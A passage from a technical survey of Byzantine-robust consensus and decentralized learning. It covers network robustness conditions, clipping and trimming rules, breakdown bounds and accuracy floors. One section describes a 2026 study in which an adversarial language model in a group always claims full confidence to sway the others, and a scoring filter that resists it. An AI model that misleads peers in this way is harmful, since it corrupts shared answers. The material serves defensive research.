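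A (2*b* + 1)-robust network always satisfies this condition. Sundaram and Gharesifard use the lemma that if each node in an *r*-robust network loses up to *r* − 1 incoming links, some node can still reach all the others. Each node in a (2*b* + 1)-robust network can therefore lose 2*b* links, *b* from Byzantine neighbours and *b* through trimming. The source component, which contains every node that can reach all the others, is also large enough, with at least 2*b* + 1 nodes. Its nodes have lost all their links from outside the component, so each had at most 2*b* neighbours there. Robustness then requires some node outside the component to have at least 2*b* + 1 neighbours inside it.

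Fang and colleagues know of no efficient way to verify their condition. For their experiments they draw random networks in which every node has more than 2*b* neighbours, because they observed that such networks often satisfy the condition. The two-group network of 100 nodes would pass this test for every *b* up to 24, so the test is not reliable for networks that were designed or that grew around existing organisations.

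### Checking a given network

Checking whether a network is 1-robust is easy, because a network is 1-robust exactly when it is connected. For larger *r*, it is easy to confirm that a network is *not* r-robust once someone has found two disjoint groups in which no node has *r* neighbours outside its own group. Confirming that a network is r-robust seems to require checking every pair of disjoint groups, and a network of only 20 nodes has about 1.7 billion such pairs.

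Zhang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network is *r*-robust is coNP-complete for every *r* of 2 or more, so a method that is fast on all networks exists only if P = NP. Their proof starts from a logic puzzle made of clauses with three true-or-false terms each, where the question is whether some assignment gives every clause at least one true and one false term. They turn the puzzle into a network that fails to be 2-robust exactly when such an assignment exists. Unless P = NP, there is also no fast algorithm whose upper bound on a network's robustness is always less than twice the true value.

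Because robustness is hard to compute, Sood and colleagues restrict their simulations of it to networks of 20 nodes. A designer can still obtain a safe lower bound quickly, since a network's robustness is at least half its algebraic connectivity, an eigenvalue that clipping rules also use. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that finding the largest F-local set is NP-hard, so a designer may be unable to work out how many Byzantine nodes the F-local model allows in a particular network.

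### The fewest links

Since checking is so hard, a designer can instead build a network whose robustness follows from its construction. Lee and Panagou (2024), in *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs*, whose interest is in teams of robots with limited range, bandwidth and energy, determine how few links are enough. An r-robust network has at least 2*r* − 1 nodes, and with exactly that many it needs at least

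$$\frac{3r(r-1)}{2}$$

links. To reach this minimum, choose *r* − 1 nodes as hubs, link each hub to every other node, and connect the remaining *r* nodes in a tree, which is a network without loops. The five-node network above is the case *r* = 3, with A and B as hubs and C, D and E in a row. For *r* = 7, which covers *F* = 3, the construction uses 63 of the 78 possible links between 13 nodes. A different construction for 14 nodes uses 67 of 91. As *r* grows, the saving over a fully linked network approaches a quarter. Lee and Panagou simulate W-MSR on both networks with *F* = 3 and Byzantine nodes that broadcast false values, and the honest nodes agree.

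These networks are dense, and small for the number of Byzantine nodes they tolerate. Larger networks can be much sparser. Linking a new node to any *r* or more nodes of an r-robust network produces a larger r-robust network. If one of two groups in the enlarged network is the new node alone, that node has at least *r* neighbours outside its group. Otherwise both groups contain older nodes, and one of those already had *r* neighbours outside its group. Adding 995 nodes with three links each to the five-node network gives a 3-robust network of 1,000 nodes with 2,994 links, or about six neighbours per node on average. No 3-robust network of that size can have an average below three.

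The more Byzantine nodes a worst-case design has to cover, the more connections it needs. For 100 Byzantine nodes among 1,000, *r* is 201, and the same method starts from a network of 401 nodes and ends with an average of about 361 neighbours per node.

Networks whose links follow geography may be unable to meet the condition. In the ring of 100 nodes described earlier, each node exchanges values with the two nearest nodes on either side. If the ring is cut into two halves, no node has more than two neighbours in the other half. The ring is therefore not 3-robust, and the theorem does not cover even one Byzantine node, however long the ring is. For sensors along a line, Zhang and colleagues show that robustness and connectivity are equal once the line is more than three radio ranges long. In a plane the two can differ widely. For example, two dense clusters of sensors form the two-group network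 again if each sensor can reach exactly one sensor in the other cluster.

### Networks with random links

The simplest random network is the Erdős–Rényi model, in which each pair of nodes has a link with probability *p*, independently of all other pairs. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any constant *r* the threshold for r-robustness is

$$p = \frac{\ln n + (r-1)\ln\ln n}{n}.$$

The probability that the network is *r*-robust tends to 1 as *n* grows if *np* exceeds ln *n* + (*r* − 1) ln ln *n* by a margin that grows without limit, however slowly. It tends to 0 if *np* falls short by such a margin. For trimming with *F* Byzantine neighbours, *r* is 2*F* + 1, so the threshold for *np* is ln *n* + 2*F* ln ln *n*.

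For *n* = 1,000 and *F* = 1, the numerator is 6.91 + 3.87, or about 10.8, which is also the average number of neighbours. This threshold is asymptotic, and using it as the setting for a network of this size is not safe. On average, about 1.4 nodes have fewer than three neighbours, and roughly three in four networks contain at least one such node, which makes 3-robustness impossible. With an average of 14 neighbours, only about one network in twelve contains such a node.

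The same threshold applies to *r*-connectivity and to the simpler property that every node has at least *r* neighbours. In a random network, the group most likely to lack a node with *r* outside neighbours is a single node, because a larger group has more members that could each have enough outside links. So in these networks trimming needs asymptotically no more links than algorithms that use the whole layout, and the two-group network practically never arises by chance. Zhao and colleagues prove similar zero-one laws for sensor networks in which two nodes can communicate only if they happen to share a cryptographic key.

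Only the links are random in these results. If a network is (2*F* + 1)-robust, the guarantee holds for every *F*-local set of Byzantine nodes, including one chosen by an attacker who has seen which links formed.

In an Erdős–Rényi network the average number of neighbours has to grow with ln *n*, because otherwise some node will by chance have too few. *Random K-out graphs* avoid this problem. Each node links to *K* others chosen at random, and links work in both directions, so every node has at least *K* neighbours. Sood and colleagues prove that such a network is r-robust with high probability if *K* is at least 2*r*, whereas earlier work required *K* to grow as *r* log *r*. If *K* is less than *r*, the network is not r-robust. The case *r* ≤ *K* < 2*r* is still open. For each *K* from 1 to 12, the robustness of 500 simulated 20-node networks always lay between ⌊*K*/2⌋ and *K*.

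With *K* = 2*r* a node has about 4*r* neighbours on average, whatever the size of the network. Sood and colleagues conclude that K-out graphs need significantly fewer links than Erdős–Rényi networks. This is true only for large networks, as the averages for 1,000 nodes show:

| *F* | Minimum for any network, 2*F* + 1 | Growth from a small robust network | Erdős–Rényi threshold | K-out graph, *K* = 2*r* |
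|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.0 | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 11 | 21.9 | 26.2 | 43.5 |
| 10 | 21 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 82.2 |

The last two columns apply results for *n* tending to infinity to a finite network. By the same formulas, the K-out graph becomes the sparser of the two at about 2,600 nodes for *F* = 1 and about ten million for *F* = 5. These sizes would be smaller if a smaller *K* turned out to be enough. Growing the network from a small robust one needs the fewest links and guarantees robustness, but nodes must join in order, each linking to *r* existing nodes. In a K-out graph, all nodes can choose their links at once, without a coordinator.

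### Groups of language models

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies r-robustness to language models that answer a question together by exchanging answers with their neighbours. Models that follow the procedure but give wrong answers also count as Byzantine. In each round, a model scores its neighbours' answers itself and discards up to *F* of those that score lower than its own, starting with the lowest. It then revises its answer using the rest. The network must be (*F* + 1)-robust so that the models remain connected after each has discarded *F* neighbours.

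This requirement is lower than the 2*F* + 1 for trimming, but the guarantee is weaker. A surviving answer may come from a Byzantine model. Lee and colleagues guarantee only that the receiving model scores it no worse than the worst answer from a reliable model, so a wrong answer that scores well can survive.

The experiments use seven models, four strong, two weak and one adversarial, with *F* = 3. The adversarial model always claims full confidence. On 100 mathematics problems, an earlier method that relies on such claims lost 9 to 18 percentage points of average accuracy during the exchange, depending on the network, while the new method gained 0.4 to 3 points. On 30 commonsense questions, the earlier method lost 32 to 55 points and the new one at most 3. The new method's advantage is just as clear when every model is linked to every other, so these results support the scoring more than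 the choice of network.

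## Clipping rules and the share of Byzantine weight a network can bear

In the two-group network of 100 nodes, trimming stalls because each node discards the only value it receives from the other group. Clipping rules keep every value but limit how far it can move the node. A node measures the distance between a neighbour's parameters and its own. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the node moves the neighbour's vector closer until the distance equals the threshold. Suppose a node at 0 gives equal weight to itself and its 50 neighbours and uses a threshold of 0.5. It counts the 1 from the other group as 0.5 and moves to 0.5/51, or about 0.01. The nodes at 1 come down by the same amount, so the gap between the groups shrinks by 2 per cent in the first round and continues to shrink. Because clipping keeps every value, false values also have some effect.

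### ClippedGossip

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, replace the plain average with

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \sum_{j \in N_i} a_{ij}\,\mathrm{clip}\big(x_j(t) - x_i(t),\, \tau_i\big), \qquad \mathrm{clip}(z,\tau) = \min\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert z\rVert}\Big)\, z.$$

Clipping shortens any difference longer than node *i*'s threshold $\tau_i$ but keeps its direction. During training, each node takes its gradient step and then combines the clipped values.

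Two honest neighbours must give each other equal weight. They can do this by telling each other how many neighbours they have and setting the weight to 1/(max(*dᵢ*, *dⱼ*) + 1), where *dᵢ* and *dⱼ* are the two counts. A Byzantine node that lies about its count still cannot raise its weight at node *i* above 1/(*dᵢ* + 1).

In the earlier example, a node holds 2.0 and receives 2.2, 300, 1.0, 2.6, 2.5, 1.4 and 1.9, where 300 and 2.5 come from Byzantine neighbours. With a weight of 1/8 for each value and a threshold of 0.94, the node counts 300 as 2.94 and 1.0 as 1.06, and moves to 2.075. If it ignored both Byzantine neighbours, it would move to 1.89. Whatever these two neighbours send, they can shift the result by at most 2 × 0.94/8, or about 0.24, in either direction.

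The choice of threshold is a compromise. A low threshold shortens honest differences, and a high one gives attackers more room. An honest value at distance *d* beyond the threshold loses *d* − τ, which is at most *d*²/τ. Let $\beta_i$ be the *Byzantine weight* of node *i*, the share of its mixing weight that falls on Byzantine neighbours. Those neighbours can move the node by at most $\beta_i\tau$. The sum of the two errors is smallest at

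$$\tau_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\beta_i}\sum_{j \in N_i \cap H} a_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}.$$

This gives the 0.94 in the example. The threshold is zero if all honest neighbours already hold the node's own value, so false values have no effect. If there are no Byzantine neighbours, the threshold is infinite and the rule becomes plain averaging.

But the sum runs over honest neighbours only, and $\beta_i$ is the weight of the others, so a node can compute the threshold only if it knows which neighbours are Byzantine. If it knew that, it could ignore them instead of clipping. He and colleagues therefore suggest a substitute, in which the node assumes an upper bound β on its Byzantine weight, takes its nearest neighbours up to a total weight of 1 − β, and uses the square root of the sum of their weighted squared distances. In the example, with β = 0.25, this gives a threshold of 0.50, about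 half the ideal one. Their theorems give no guarantee for this substitute or for the constant threshold of 1 that they use by default in training experiments on handwritten digits.

One experiment shows the advantage of ClippedGossip over discarding rules even without an attack. Two fully linked groups of ten nodes are joined by a single link in a dumbbell shape. One group has only images of the digits 0 to 4, the other only 5 to 9. The trimmed mean and the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the received vectors, both reach an accuracy of 50 per cent. They suppress models from the other group, which look like outliers. ClippedGossip does as well as plain averaging. With a second link between the groups, the trimmed mean and the geometric median still reach only 50 per cent.

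Another experiment puts 11 Byzantine nodes around a ring of five honest ones, so that one honest node has mostly Byzantine neighbours. ClippedGossip still trains a good model, but the trimmed mean does not. This result is weaker evidence, because all five honest nodes draw their data from the same distribution and could each have trained alone.

### The condition and its constants

The guarantee for ClippedGossip depends on the *spectral gap* γ of the honest subgraph, the network left when the Byzantine nodes and their links are removed. In this subgraph, each honest node moves the weight it gave its Byzantine neighbours to its own value. One round of plain averaging on the subgraph multiplies the honest nodes' distance from their average by at most 1 − γ. The gap is 0 if the honest subgraph is disconnected and close to 1 if all honest nodes are linked to one another.

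Let β now be the largest Byzantine weight at any honest node. He and colleagues prove that one round of ClippedGossip, with the ideal threshold, multiplies the distance by at most

$$1 - \gamma + \sqrt{32\,\beta}.$$

The nodes are certain to move closer together only if β is below γ²/32. For training, where gradient steps keep driving the nodes apart, the theorem requires β to be of the order of γ².

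The phrase "of the order of" omits a large constant, as the proof requires β ≤ γ²/10,240. Even in a complete network, where γ is about 1, the permitted share is about 0.00977 per cent, so with equal weights the theorem covers a single Byzantine node only if the network has more than 10,000 nodes. He and colleagues remark that better inequalities would tighten the constants, and that ClippedGossip performs well in practice when a sixth of the nodes are Byzantine. However, they write that clipping "provably ensures robustness" at, for example, γ = 0.35 and a Byzantine share of 10 per cent. For that γ, their proof allows a share of only 0.0012 per cent.

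### Disagreement and unequal influence

In 2023 Wu, Chen and Ling identified two problems with using a robust rule from server-based learning in a network without a server. One is that the honest nodes may never reach a common model, as in the two-group network. Lie He and colleagues observed this when they trained models on the dumbbell network using colour photographs, with no Byzantine nodes and similar data everywhere. With the trimmed mean or the geometric median, the average model within each group was more than 80 per cent accurate, but the average over both groups was less than 30 per cent accurate because the groups had settled on different solutions.

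The other problem concerns the mixing matrix, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the weight that node *i* gives to node *j*. Each row sums to one. If the columns do not, some nodes count for more than others. Suppose three honest nodes in a line hold 0, 7 and 0, and each repeatedly replaces its value with the equal-weight average of its own and its neighbours' values. They agree on 3, although the true average is 2.33, because the middle node appears in all three averages and each end node in only two. Filtering can create the same imbalance in a network with balanced weights, since node *i* may discard the value of node *j* while *j* keeps that of *i*. The network then minimises a weighted sum of the losses instead of their plain average.

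Wu, Chen and Ling's own rule is the *iterative outlier scissor*. A node averages all the vectors it has, including its own, and removes the one furthest from that average. It does this *F* times, then uses the average of the remaining vectors.

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-Then-CLIP Aggregation*, each honest node first filters its neighbours' values and then clips those that remain. Filtering removes extreme values such as 300, which would still have as much influence as the threshold allows if they were only clipped. Clipping then limits the effect of moderately false values that survive the filter. The method is meant for nodes with different data, where an honest node with unusual data is hard to distinguish from a Byzantine one.

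### CS+ and the breakdown bound

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, found much better constants by analysing clipping and trimming together. They also proved a limit that applies to every algorithm. They measure the honest subgraph by its algebraic connectivity, μ₂, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian matrix. This matrix has each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each link. If every link has weight 1, the Byzantine weight at a node is its number of Byzantine neighbours, which is at most *F*.

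In their framework a node adds up the differences between its own vector and its neighbours', using a robust sum *R*, and takes a step of size η:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - \eta\, R\big(\{x_i - x_j : j \in N_i\}\big).$$

The ideal output of *R* is the sum of the honest differences. A rule has quality ρ if its squared error is at most ρ*F* times the sum of the squared honest differences, whichever *F* neighbours are Byzantine. A rule with a constant clipping threshold does not satisfy this bound for any ρ.

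Their rule, CS+, sets the threshold at the 2*F*-th largest of the distances to the node's neighbours. In the example with *F* = 2, the distances in descending order are 298, 1.0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so the threshold is 0.6. The node needs to know *F* but not who is Byzantine. The choice of 2*F* works as follows:

1. Of the 2*F* clipped neighbours, at most *F* are Byzantine, so at least *F* are honest.
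2. Each clipped honest difference of length *d* loses *d* − τ, and the Byzantine neighbours contribute at most *F*τ.
3. Since there are at least *F* clipped honest neighbours, the terms −τ cancel the *F*τ. The error is at most the sum of the clipped honest distances.
4. At most 2*F* distances are in that sum, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its square is at most 2*F* times the sum of all the squared honest distances. Hence ρ = 2.

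If η is small enough, one round multiplies the honest nodes' mean squared distance from their starting average by at most 1 − η(μ₂ − 2ρ*F*). The μ₂ term is the pull of honest neighbours towards agreement, and 2ρ*F* is the most that the attack can undo. CS+ has ρ = 2, so it makes progress whenever 4*F* < μ₂. Gaucher and colleagues also show that ClippedGossip with its ideal threshold has ρ = 4, so it makes progress if 8*F* < μ₂. This guarantee covers only a single round. Over many rounds the honest nodes still reach agreement, but the attack can shift their average slightly each round, and the total shift may exceed their initial spread.

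The limit for every algorithm is 2*F* < μ₂. If 2*F* ≥ μ₂, then for any algorithm there is a network with those values on which it fails to bring the honest nodes closer to their average. CS+ therefore tolerates half as many Byzantine neighbours as the limit allows. Closing the gap would require a rule with ρ = 1. Clipping can achieve this if the threshold depends on which neighbours are honest, but whether a usable rule can do so is an open question.

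**A complete network.** If *h* honest nodes are all linked to one another, μ₂ equals *h*, and every Byzantine node is a neighbour of every honest one, so *F* = *b*. The limit becomes *h* > 2*b*, the familiar requirement that fewer than a third of the nodes be Byzantine. CS+ needs *h* > 4*b*, or fewer than a fifth. For 900 honest nodes the conditions allow these numbers of Byzantine nodes:

| Result | Condition | Byzantine nodes allowed | Share of network |
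|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any algorithm | 2*F* < μ₂ | 449 | 33% |
| CS+ | 4*F* < μ₂ | 224 | 20% |
| ClippedGossip, ideal threshold, new analysis | 8*F* < μ₂ | 112 | 11% |
| Iterative outlier scissor | 8*F*√*h* ≤ μ₂ | 3 | 0.3% |
| ClippedGossip, original proof for training | β ≤ γ²/10,240 | 0 | 0% |

The large gap between the last two rows and the others comes from the proofs and is weak evidence of how the rules perform. The iterative outlier scissor's guarantee also weakens as the network grows, because of the factor √*h*.

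To prove the limit, Gaucher and colleagues use a sparse network of three fully linked groups of *m* nodes. Each node also has *k* neighbours in each of the other two groups. One group is Byzantine, so every honest node has *k* Byzantine neighbours, and μ₂ is 2*k*. Suppose the first group holds 0, the second sends 0 and the third sends 1. If the third group is Byzantine, all honest nodes already agree on 0, so a sound algorithm must leave them there. If the second group is Byzantine, the first receives the same messages, so it must also stay at 0.

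Suppose the first group holds 0 and the second holds 1, while the Byzantine third group sends 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Neither honest group can change its value. With *m* = 50 and *k* = 2, each honest node has 51 honest neighbours and only two Byzantine ones, yet no algorithm works. Adding links within the groups does not help.

In that example a third of all nodes are Byzantine, so linking every pair of nodes would not have helped either. He and colleagues give an example with a single Byzantine node. Two large groups are joined by one link, and the Byzantine node is linked to one member of each. The first group holds 0. In the first case the second group also holds 0, and the Byzantine node pretends to connect to a third group that holds 1. In the second case the second group holds 1 and the imaginary group holds 0. The true average is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second,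 but the first group receives the same messages in both, so its answer must be wrong in at least one. The attacker controls only two links, however large the groups are. The attack depends on the first group not knowing the layout of the network, since otherwise it would know that the third group does not exist.

The limit applies to guarantees that rely only on μ₂ and *F*, so a particular network may tolerate more. The two-group network of 100 nodes has μ₂ = 2, so one Byzantine neighbour per node reaches the limit, although algorithms that know the whole layout can withstand many more. The ring of 100 nodes has a μ₂ of about 0.02, a hundredth of what these guarantees require for even one Byzantine neighbour per node.

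Gaucher and colleagues test the rules near the limit by training a digit classifier on two honest groups of 13 nodes, with each node linked to eight in the other group. Here μ₂ is 16, so CS+ has a guarantee for up to three Byzantine neighbours per honest node, and no guarantee of this kind is possible from eight upwards. The strongest attack uses the eigenvector of μ₂, which splits the network into its two least connected parts. The Byzantine nodes send each honest node that node's own value plus a push towards its side of the split. This attack damages ClippedGossip, a trimming rule and the iterative outlier scissor more than older attacks, while CS+ withstands it well. They ran each training setting only once, so small differences between the rules mean little.

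### How placement changes the bound

The condition 4*F* < μ₂ applies to the honest subgraph, which a designer cannot identify even with a full map of the network, because they don't know which nodes are Byzantine. Gaucher and colleagues point out that the same network may satisfy the condition when the Byzantine nodes are well spread and violate it when an attacker chooses their positions.

Suppose that 10 of 100 nodes are hubs, linked to every other node. The other 90 form two groups of 45, fully linked inside but with no links between them. The algebraic connectivity μ₂ of the honest subgraph then equals the number of honest hubs. With two Byzantine nodes, some honest node always has both as neighbours, so *F* = 2 and CS+ needs μ₂ to be above 8. If neither Byzantine node is a hub, μ₂ is 10, and if one is, μ₂ is 9. Both are hubs in 45 of the 4,950 possible pairs, and μ₂ is then 8, so the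 condition fails. If the Byzantine nodes are placed at random, the guarantee of CS+ therefore holds with probability 99.1 per cent, but an attacker who can corrupt any two nodes can remove it by picking two hubs.

A worst-case design has to satisfy the condition for every possible honest subgraph. Unlike r-robustness, this can be tested quickly, because removing a node lowers the algebraic connectivity by at most 1. If the whole network's algebraic connectivity is above 5*b*, it stays above 4*b* after any *b* nodes are removed, so CS+ works wherever the Byzantine nodes are. In a complete network, this again limits the Byzantine share to one fifth.

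Passing the test requires a densely connected network, because every node in a network that is not complete has at least as many neighbours as the algebraic connectivity. With 100 Byzantine nodes among 1,000, each node needs more than 500 neighbours, whereas the trimmed mean requires at least 201.

Clipping does not extend worst-case agreement to sparser networks either. An honest subgraph with μ₂ above 4*F* is always (2*F* + 1)-robust, so wherever CS+ has its guarantee with equal link weights, trimming would also bring the honest nodes to agreement. CS+ adds a bound on how far the attack can move the honest average and a rate at which the nodes approach one another. The trimming theorem guarantees only that they agree on some value between the honest extremes.

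## The accuracy lost to robust aggregation

Trimming and clipping can bring the honest nodes to agreement, but the value they agree on is usually not the minimiser of their average loss. Part of the resulting error is unavoidable, because a Byzantine node can behave exactly like an honest node with unusual data. The rest comes from the aggregation rule, which discards honest values along with false ones. It remains even when every node is honest, but a designer can reduce it by using a smaller *F*, if that can be justified.

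### Why no algorithm always finds the exact optimum

Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, use a short example to prove that no algorithm can always find the exact minimum of the average honest loss. Four nodes, one of them Byzantine, all follow the algorithm correctly. Node 1 has the loss (x + 1)², node 4 has (x − 1)², and nodes 2 and 3 have x². If node 4 is Byzantine, the average honest loss has its minimum at −1/3. If node 1 is Byzantine, the minimum is at +1/3. Nodes 2 and 3 receive the same messages in both cases, so they must give the same answer, which is at least 1/3 away from the right one in one of the cases. More links or rounds would not help, since the messages would still be the same.

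*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) tries to identify Byzantine nodes statistically and exclude them instead of tolerating them. Exclusion can remove the error from robust aggregation only if the Byzantine nodes' messages differ from those an honest node might send.

Sundaram and Gharesifard's theorem, described earlier, is that one undetectable node can steer any always-exact algorithm. It also implies that a secure algorithm can lose accuracy even when nobody attacks. In the published proof, the attacker pretends to have the loss *nL*|x − a|, where *L* is an upper bound on the slopes of the other losses, so this one loss outweighs all the others combined. If an honest node really has this loss, the right answer is *a*, but a secure algorithm cannot return *a* because the node might be Byzantine. It therefore gives a wrong answer in some networks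 where every node is honest. Sundaram and Gharesifard call this a "tradeoff between optimality and resilience".

Su and Vaidya aim for a weaker target, the minimiser of a weighted average of the honest losses that gives positive weight to as many honest nodes as possible. In one of their algorithms, for fully connected networks with *n* > 3*b*, every node broadcasts its entire loss function. At each point x, a node discards the *b* steepest upward slopes and the *b* steepest downward slopes, and it outputs a point where the remaining slopes sum to zero. In the four-node example this gives 0, halfway between the two possible right answers, and no algorithm can do better.

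At x = 0 the losses x² have zero gradient but (x + 1)² does not, so 0 minimises a weighted average only if node 1 has zero weight. In general, no algorithm can guarantee a weight above zero to more than |*H*| − *b* honest nodes. With 10 Byzantine nodes among 100, that limit is 80 of the 90 honest nodes, and the algorithm gives at least 80 of them a weight of 1/160 or more, compared with 1/90 under equal weighting. The nodes with the most unusual data are the ones at risk of exclusion. In their later paper, Su and Vaidya suggest treating the weights as a measure of fairness, and by that measure protecting the others is unfair to a hospital with atypical patients.

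### The floor that heterogeneity sets

How large the error must be depends on how much the honest nodes' losses differ. The usual measure of this *heterogeneity* is a number *G* such that, at every point x,

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_H(x)\rVert^2 \le G^2,$$

where $f_H$ is the average honest loss. The four-node example extends to any *n* and *b*. Let *b* nodes have the loss (x + 1)², another *b* have (x − 1)², and the rest x². One of the two outlying groups is Byzantine, and nobody can tell which. The best single answer is again 0, where the slope of the average honest loss has size 2*b*/(*n* − *b*). The spread of the honest slopes is *G*² = 4*b*(*n* − 2*b*)/(*n* − *b*)². Dividing the squared slope by this spread gives

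$$\lVert \nabla f_H \rVert^2 = \frac{b}{n-2b}\,G^2.$$

At the true optimum the slope would be zero. With 10 Byzantine nodes among 100, its square is an eighth of *G*².

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the general lower bound, which it credits to Karimireddy, He and Jaggi. An algorithm that works for all smooth losses with heterogeneity *G* cannot guarantee a squared gradient below order (*b*/*n*)*G*². The paper shows that gradient descent with a server can match this bound up to a constant factor. It calls an aggregation rule robust with coefficient κ if the rule's squared error in estimating the honest average is at most κ times the spread of the honest vectors, whichever *b* nodes are Byzantine. With such a rule, the squared gradient after *T* steps is at most 4κ*G*² plus a term that shrinks as 1/*T*.

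No rule can have a κ below *b*/(*n* − 2*b*). For *n* = 100 and *b* = 10 that limit is 0.125, while the proven coefficients are 0.84 for the trimmed mean, 5.1 for the median and 6.8 for Krum. With a single Byzantine node the limit falls to 0.01 and the trimmed mean's coefficient to 0.06, but the coefficients for the median and Krum stay above 4. Allouah and colleagues reduce κ to the order of *b*/*n* with *nearest neighbour mixing*, which replaces each vector with the average of the *n* − *b* vectors closest to it, itself included, before any of these rules is applied.

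Placing the Byzantine nodes at random does not lower the error floor, although an average-case design can use fewer links and discard fewer honest values. The Byzantine nodes in the argument follow the algorithm and lie only about their losses, adopting the mirror image of the losses of some honest outliers. They can do this whoever their neighbours are.

Under the F-local model the floor can be much higher than one would expect from *F*, because a method has to withstand every F-local set, including the largest. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that any secure algorithm can have poor accuracy on networks with large F-local sets. In the ring of 100 nodes, every fifth node together form a 1-local set of 20, and the nodes next to them clockwise form another. One set can be Byzantine and the other honest with unusual data. The floor is then a third of *G*², although no honest node has more than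 one Byzantine neighbour.

A single bound *G* does not even exist for some ordinary tasks. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example from least-squares regression, in which two honest nodes have the slopes x and 0. Their spread is x²/4, which grows without limit. The paper therefore allows the spread to be as large as *G*² + *B*²‖∇*f_H*‖², so that it can grow with the slope of the average loss. No algorithm then has a guarantee once the Byzantine share reaches 1/(2 + *B*²). For *B* = 0 this is the familiar one half, but for *B*² = 8 it is only a tenth. Below that share, the factor in the floor becomes

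$$\frac{b}{n-(2+B^2)\,b}.$$

With 10 Byzantine nodes among 100 and *B* = 2, the error *bG*²/(*n* − (2 + *B*²)*b*) is 0.25*G*², twice its value for *B* = 0. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) proves a matching result for particular aggregation rules, showing that an error of order κ*G*²/(1 − κ*B*²) is tight. The two expressions are identical when κ has its smallest possible value, *b*/(*n* − 2*b*).

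### When the unavoidable loss disappears

Mao, Data and colleagues (2024) sort earlier work into three cases in *Decentralized Optimization Resilient Against Local Data Poisoning Attacks*. If all the losses have the same single minimiser, for instance because all nodes draw on the same dataset, each honest node could find it alone, and cooperation only speeds up training. If some losses have several minimisers but the global minimiser minimises every loss, a node needs the others to find it, and exact recovery is possible despite Byzantine nodes. If the global minimiser does not minimise every loss, exact recovery is impossible in general.

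The second case is a form of redundancy, which Su and Vaidya illustrate with three honest sensors and one Byzantine one. The unknown state consists of two numbers. One honest sensor measures the first number, another measures the second, and the third measures their sum. No sensor can determine the state alone, but any two can. The limit of |*H*| − *b* guarantees weight to two honest sensors here, and every weighted average that includes two of them has its minimum at the true state. The excluded sensor's information was already available from the other two. (Su and Vaidya's own algorithm handles only a single parameter, so the example shows what the weaker target is worth and not what their method achieves.)

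Data from one common distribution come close to the first case, though with finite samples the nodes' losses still differ by chance. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied this setting with a server and *N* independent examples at each node. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, the best achievable distance from the true parameters is

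$$\frac{b}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}.$$

The first term is the error the Byzantine nodes add, and the second is the ordinary error of learning from all *nN* examples. Both shrink as *N* grows. The first exceeds the second only when *b* is greater than √*n*, so for 100 nodes the two are equal at 10 Byzantine nodes. The sum is then 0.2/√*N*, so cooperating is still clearly better than training alone, which gives an error of 1/√*N*.

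### Honest values that the rule discards

In a network with 10 Byzantine nodes, an honest node with 21 neighbours needs *F* = 10 under worst-case placement. The trimmed mean then discards 20 of the 21 received values and averages the remaining one with the node's own. If random placement justified *F* = 4, the node would discard eight values and average the remaining 13 with its own.

The table shows the accuracy lost to trimming in two situations where no neighbour is Byzantine. In the first, the 22 values are independent and normally distributed around the correct value with variance σ². In the second, the nodes have different data, so six neighbours hold 1 while the node itself and the other 15 neighbours hold 0.

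| *F* | Values averaged | Variance of the result | Result when six neighbours hold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 0.045σ² | 0.27 |
| 4 | 14 | 0.052σ² | 0.14 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.27σ² | 0 |

With *F* = 4, the variance is about 14 per cent higher than for the plain average. The increase is smaller than the drop from 22 values to 14 suggests, because the values kept are the middle ones and not a random selection. With *F* = 10, the variance is about six times that of the plain average. Nearly all of it comes from the node's own value, which now has half the weight. The one neighbour's value that is kept is quite precise, because it is the median of 21.

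The last column matters more when the nodes' data differ. Random scatter partly cancels over many rounds, but losing the six neighbours' influence shifts the result in the same direction every round. With *F* = 10, their data have no influence on this node.

Any rule that withstands *F* Byzantine nodes loses accuracy in this way, not only trimming. By the definition of κ, such a rule must return the common vector whenever *n* − *F* vectors are identical, because their spread is zero. It therefore ignores the other *F* vectors, even if they are honest. If those *F* nodes hold 1 and the rest hold 0, the true average is *F*/*n* but the rule returns 0, so its squared error is *F*/(*n* − *F*) times the spread of all *n* values. Yang, Shi and Li (2025) prove in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that the worst-case error without an attack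 grows with the number of Byzantine nodes that a rule can tolerate. The median is in effect a trimmed mean with the largest possible *F*. For 100 values, its no-attack coefficient is 49/51, or 0.96, compared with 0.11 for the trimmed mean with *F* = 10.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, cover the cases in between, where *b* nodes are Byzantine and the rule tolerates *F* ≥ *b*. The squared gradient that remains after training with a server is of order

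$$\frac{F}{n-b-F}\,G^2,$$

and they prove lower and upper bounds of this order. With 10 Byzantine nodes among 100, the factor is 0.125 for *F* = 10 and 0.8 for *F* = 40. If *F* is below *b*, some rules and losses make the training diverge. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) obtains its lower bound in the manner of Su and Vaidya, from two problems with different minima for which a robust rule returns the same result, and the bound holds even if no node is Byzantine.

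### Measured accuracy with and without attackers

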